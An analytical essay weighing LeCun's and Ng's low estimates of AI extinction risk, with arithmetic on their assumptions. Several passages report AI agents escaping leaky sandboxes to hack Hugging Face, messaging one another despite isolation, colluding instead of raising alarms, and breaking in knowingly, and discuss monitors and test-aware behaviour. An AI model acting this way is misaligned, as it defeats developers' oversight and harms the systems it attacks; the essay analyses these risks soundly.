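They can, on generous assumptions. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI to seek power, its guardrails to fail, people to miss the fault until it is too late, and other AIs to be unable to stop it. If each of these has a 10% chance, and they are independent, the probability of all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

This illustrative calculation isn't LeCun's, but it shows that someone can reach his supposed figure without being extremely sure about any one step. To get down to 1 in a million, they would have to give each step about a 3% chance.

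The argument is weakest in assuming that the safeguards would fail independently. A race between companies could lead them to skimp on guardrails and cut testing short, and it could leave the AI police with the same faults as the AI they are supposed to stop. If there is a 1% chance of something that defeats all the safeguards together, the total risk is at least 1%. LeCun would therefore need to be very confident that no such common cause exists, and the history of turbojets can't justify that confidence.

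### What LLMs can't do

LeCun also thinks today's AI is on the wrong track. He told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs have none of these or only primitive versions. He estimated that an LLM's training text is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through her eyes, 50 times as much. The *Highlights* post checked his numbers and found another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that was about a tenth of his, which would reduce the ratio to five.

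LeCun also argued mathematically that an LLM's answers are less likely to be right the longer they get. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of making the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption", and it doesn't hold if a system can notice its mistakes and go back.

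The results of 2026 are strong evidence against LeCun's 2024 claim that LLMs "certainly can't plan". AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI repeats knowledge humanity already has, except in mathematics and software development.

LeCun explained these exceptions in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika. He said a computer can run a program or check a proof, so an AI can rate its own attempts in those fields. Elsewhere it usually needs people to judge them. He also says systems that generate many answers and pick the best are no longer pure LLMs. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that AI understands the physical world, and LeCun can still be right that it needs new ideas for that.

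Software, though, is a very large exception when it comes to p(doom). Researchers build better AI by writing software, and hackers use it to break into power grids and banks. LeCun often points out that LLMs can't learn to clear the dinner table as a ten-year-old can, but an AI wouldn't need that skill to cause a disaster online.

The limits of LLMs affect when dangerous AI might arrive more than whether it will. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In 2024 he said this would take at least a decade and probably much more, while Digital Watch's conference session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, reports him as optimistic about 5–10 years. A delay of that length does little to lower p(doom) if the estimate has no deadline.

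If he is wrong about LLMs, his argument for safety is weaker too, because the most powerful AIs would then be the kind he called uncontrollable. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further on chosen examples) not to give dangerous answers. But he had told Fridman that fine-tuning covers perhaps 80% of what people ask, and that anyone can break the system with a prompt unlike those in its training.

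### "Zero concerns"

LeCun's tone has hardly changed since 2023, when he told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. In Seoul he called a takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report supports him on that last point, as it also found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

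LeCun does fear that a few companies could control everyone's information through proprietary AI. He told Fridman that this concentration of power was "a much bigger danger than everything else". Some people would call it doom if the companies kept that control permanently, so part of LeCun's disagreement with them may be about what "doom" means.

Forlini interviewed LeCun for an article that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, when several AI agents had recently gone rogue. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without a person directing them. LeCun had "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, for being "leaky and horribly designed", and called the incidents "totally preventable".

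He may well be right about the cause, and developers can fix an insecure sandbox. But the agents broke out while doing what they were asked to do, without needing any desire to dominate, which is a small example of the danger from subgoals. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same criticism that week, and gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun's low estimate depends on developers building guardrails for machines much more capable than these agents, and by his own account many of them can't yet build a secure sandbox.

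## How did Andrew Ng reach one in ten million, and is extinction talk a scare tactic?

Ng has published a calculation that puts the probability at one in ten million, although he meant it to illustrate a method. That figure is a thousand times lower than the 0.01% that people attribute to LeCun, for which nobody has published a calculation. Six months before publishing his, Ng was asking people to explain the danger to him.

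### "I don't get it"

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng responded the following week in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He worried about bias, wrong answers, lost jobs and concentration of power, but he expected AI to do much more good than harm.

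He also recommended the website Pessimists Archive, which documents old fears about technology, including that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. It is weak evidence about AI because it collects fears that turned out to be wrong. A base rate for alarms about technology would also have to include the correct ones, such as the alarm about asbestos.

Ng respected some of the people who had signed the statement and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people who might be able to explain the risk, and to report back. By December he had spoken with many of the most prominent people worried about it, but he still didn't understand the risk.

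Ng explained why in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted for a 6 December 2023 meeting on AI's risks. He wrote that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove it couldn't. He could not prove that AI won't kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

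That is a good reply to anyone who offers only a possibility, but Bengio offers more. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian MPs that nobody has a crystal ball, but that computer science arguments explain how the bad scenarios could happen. Instrumental convergence is one such argument, and unlike the aliens, the machines it applies to are something companies are trying to build. Still, explaining how something could happen doesn't establish whether its probability is 10% or one in a million.

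### Why not ask the experts?

Ng thinks surveys will get the answer wrong because people overestimate very unlikely events. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami in California will picture tsunamis and so tend to set the probability too high. Ng argues that if the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.0001%, people, including AI scientists, will probably give a higher number. He wanted a better method than "taking the average of people's opinions".

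One high answer can distort an average. If nine people say 0.0001% and one says 50%, the average is about 5%, while the median is 0.0001%. The AI Impacts survey avoids this problem by reporting medians. But a median doesn't help if nearly everyone overestimates. That could happen, judging by the experiment in which answers fell nearly a millionfold when people gave odds instead of percentages.

Ng's argument assumes that the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute. People who say 5% are overestimating the risk if it is 0.0001%, but underestimating it if it is 10%. We can't tell from Kahneman's research which of these is true of AI.

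### Three steps to extinction

Ng instead proposes making a Fermi estimate for each possible catastrophe. He works through one example, in which an AI takes over and kills every human within the next 100 years.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1% | Today's best AIs already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm |
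| Other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Under 1% | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The rogue AI gains the ability to kill everyone | Under 1% | It would probably have to make the Earth uninhabitable, and tools that could do so, such as nuclear weapons, have safeguards |

Taking each figure at its upper limit gives

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000.

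At that rate, as Ng points out, we should expect this scenario to cause extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng described the calculation as hypothetical and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, including the assumption that the AI that kills everyone would be one of the leading ones. He wrote that a more rigorous study would give a more accurate answer, but he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported one in 10 million as Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction by any means, although Ng had calculated it as an example for only one scenario.

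Ng also asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, and require them to develop realistic risk scenarios and quantify the chance of each. So although he objects to getting such probabilities from opinion polls, he doesn't share the Cosmos Institute's view that they have no meaning.

### Changing the numbers

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

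P(extinction) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped, given rogue) × P(able to kill everyone, given rogue and not stopped).

This makes the second and third steps more likely than they look on their own. If a leading AI has gone rogue despite its developer's precautions, those precautions are probably worse than Ng expects. The other AIs, like LeCun's AI police, could have the same fault or be bad at spotting it. An AI that has got past all the others is likely to be unusually capable, which would also help it get past the safeguards on weapons.

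Suppose that we keep Ng's 0.1% for the first step, but put the second at 50% and the third at 20%. The result is

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

That is a thousand times Ng's figure and happens to equal the 0.01% attributed to LeCun. The 50% and 20% are only illustrations and have no better evidence behind them than Ng's two 1% figures.

The first step is also demanding, because the 0.1% has to cover every leading AI that anyone builds in 100 years. Even if only one new leading AI appeared each year, and the AIs' chances of going rogue were independent, each one's chance could be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

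If the first step were 10% instead, with the others still at 50% and 20%, the total would be 1%. To reach 10%, somebody who accepted the 50% and 20% would have to be certain that a leading AI will go rogue. An advantage of Ng's method is that people with a high p(doom) have to say whether they think a rogue AI would be nearly unstoppable, or whether most of their number comes from somewhere else.

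Catastrophe could well come by one of several routes that Ng's scenario leaves out. Several AIs might act together, or the dangerous AI might not be one of the leading ones. Ng lists hackers who use AI to find security flaws, and hostile states or terrorists who use it to make a bioweapon, but he gives no probability for either. His third step also requires the death of every human, so the calculation doesn't cover an AI that takes permanent control and leaves people alive, an outcome that most definitions of p(doom) would include.

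Ng compares AI's help with bioweapons to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. The advice is sensible (find a good coach, train hard), but winning is still very difficult, and so is the laboratory work for a weapon. He also suggests that AI will probably let drug companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a terrorist group design dangerous organisms, which would give an early warning. He deserves credit for naming something people could observe before a catastrophe. But the warning might come too late, because a cure has to be safe and pass clinical trials and a weapon doesn't.

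Ignoring other people's opinions can also distort an estimate. If Ng gave just a 1% chance that Hinton's lower figure of 10% is right, his own probability of extinction by AI would have to be at least 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the result of his example. To keep his total at one in ten million, he could give Hinton no more than a one in a million chance of being right, which would be strangely low for a scientist he says he respects.

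### What evidence could fix the inputs?

Experiments could help most with the second step. Researchers could have one AI attempt something harmful while others monitor it, and count how often the monitors miss the attempt. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence for Ng's "under 1%", at least under the conditions of the test. Equally good evidence for "under 0.1%" would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

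Ng informally began the first step in 2023, when he tried to get GPT-4 to kill everybody and reported that he had failed. But we could learn little about the AIs of 2090 from his attempt or even from a much larger experiment, and an AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Accidents are also evidence. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that agents at several AI companies had acted beyond their developers' intent since the spring. In one incident, which ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The agents that broke in did so despite recognising that it was unethical.

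Ng gave the first step a low probability because AIs know what people want, but these agents knew and broke in anyway. He gave the second step a low probability partly because he expected AIs to raise the alarm about one another, but these agents cooperated. The Batch takes a calmer view because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. OpenAI blamed tasks the agents couldn't finish and training that had rewarded cheating. It also said that monitors it hadn't been using would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. The newsletter concludes that the solution is better engineering and safety practices, not a pause. That is reasonable for this incident, but monitors can keep the probability of the second step under 1% only if companies reliably use them.

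### Pulling up the ladder

Ng accepted in his Senate statement that some of the many well-informed people who talk about extinction were sincere, but he thought others had something to gain. In his view, large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, so they promote fear to get licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also thought that non-profits raised funds to fight dangers they had made up, and that individuals got attention and speaking fees.

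He had been blunter about the companies that October in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. Business Insider quotes him calling the idea of extinction "a weapon for lobbyists", and SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation.

Ng does want governments to regulate applications of AI, but not the underlying technology. An electric motor can power a blender, a car or a bioweapons laboratory, so he thinks governments should regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. When a White House order used computing power to judge an AI model's risk, he compared it to regulating motors by their horsepower.

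The charge against the companies has some basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, the same month he signed the statement on extinction. But the effect of licensing depends on who would need a licence. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A rule that applied only to such clusters would mostly burden the largest companies, though it could also hurt start-ups that build on large open-source models.

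Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. His case shows that corporate interest can't explain all of the warnings, though some companies may still exaggerate.

### Science fiction in 2026

Ng returned to the subject in March 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He mainly criticised organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He cited a large British study of such messages, which found that warnings about extinction largely failed, while warnings about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. Ng was pleased that the extinction message had failed and wrote that "our community beat it back".

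This finding makes it harder to call extinction talk a scare tactic. A campaigner who cared only about what works would have dropped it. People who kept warning about extinction after the warnings had failed to persuade the public are more likely to believe what they say, unless they were addressing investors or politicians instead.

Ng compared fear of AI to fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies worked for years to create, and which led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. But we know that fears of nuclear power were overblown because researchers can count the deaths from reactors and from burning coal and oil, not because oil companies had a motive to spread those fears. Researchers have nothing comparable to count for extinction by AI.

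By September, Coxon's resignation had brought extinction back into the news. Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He also said that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom to get publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. He had made the same comparison to science fiction about two years earlier in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*.

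The Next Web looked into the wave of posts that followed the resignation and, as Constantin reported, found imitation rather than coordination. Tech workers had turned the format into an in-joke, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones. That is evidence against an organised campaign, but companies can benefit from the same fear without coordinating. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains how they might benefit: if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, a message that is effective for raising money but scares customers.

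### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

Many of the people who warn of extinction clearly believe what they say. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Amodei was already discussing the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

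Some people who reject the warnings accept that they are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that the insiders aren't just marketing and really think their technology might end humanity, but that this is no reason for anybody else to believe them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 but defends Coxon against false claims about his career and politics.

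Alexander goes too far when he calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", because someone can sincerely fear AI and also favour rules that suit his company. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Depending on how the government slowed development, this could cost the companies money or protect their lead over newcomers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Ng's worry about companies writing their own rules but still thinks the government should regulate.

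Ng has interests too. Burdensome rules could hurt the start-ups that AI Fund creates, and he launched a series of online AI courses called deeplearning.ai, according to Vara (2018), in *Q&A*. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he argues that talk of extinction does harm partly by scaring young people away from the field, which would also mean fewer students for AI courses. His interests are mixed, however, because he sits on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

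Bengio describes a less commercial motive for playing down the risk. He told the BBC that facing it is emotionally challenging for people who, like him, have built their careers and identities around AI. This could apply to Ng and LeCun, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong, just as speaking fees aren't evidence against the people they criticise.

A roofer who says that a roof needs replacing stands to profit, but the roof may still leak, so it makes sense to ask someone who doesn't sell roofs. If AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, their warnings wouldn't be evidence either way. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance before hearing them should still give it 5% afterwards, and would need some other reason to lower that estimate to one in ten million.
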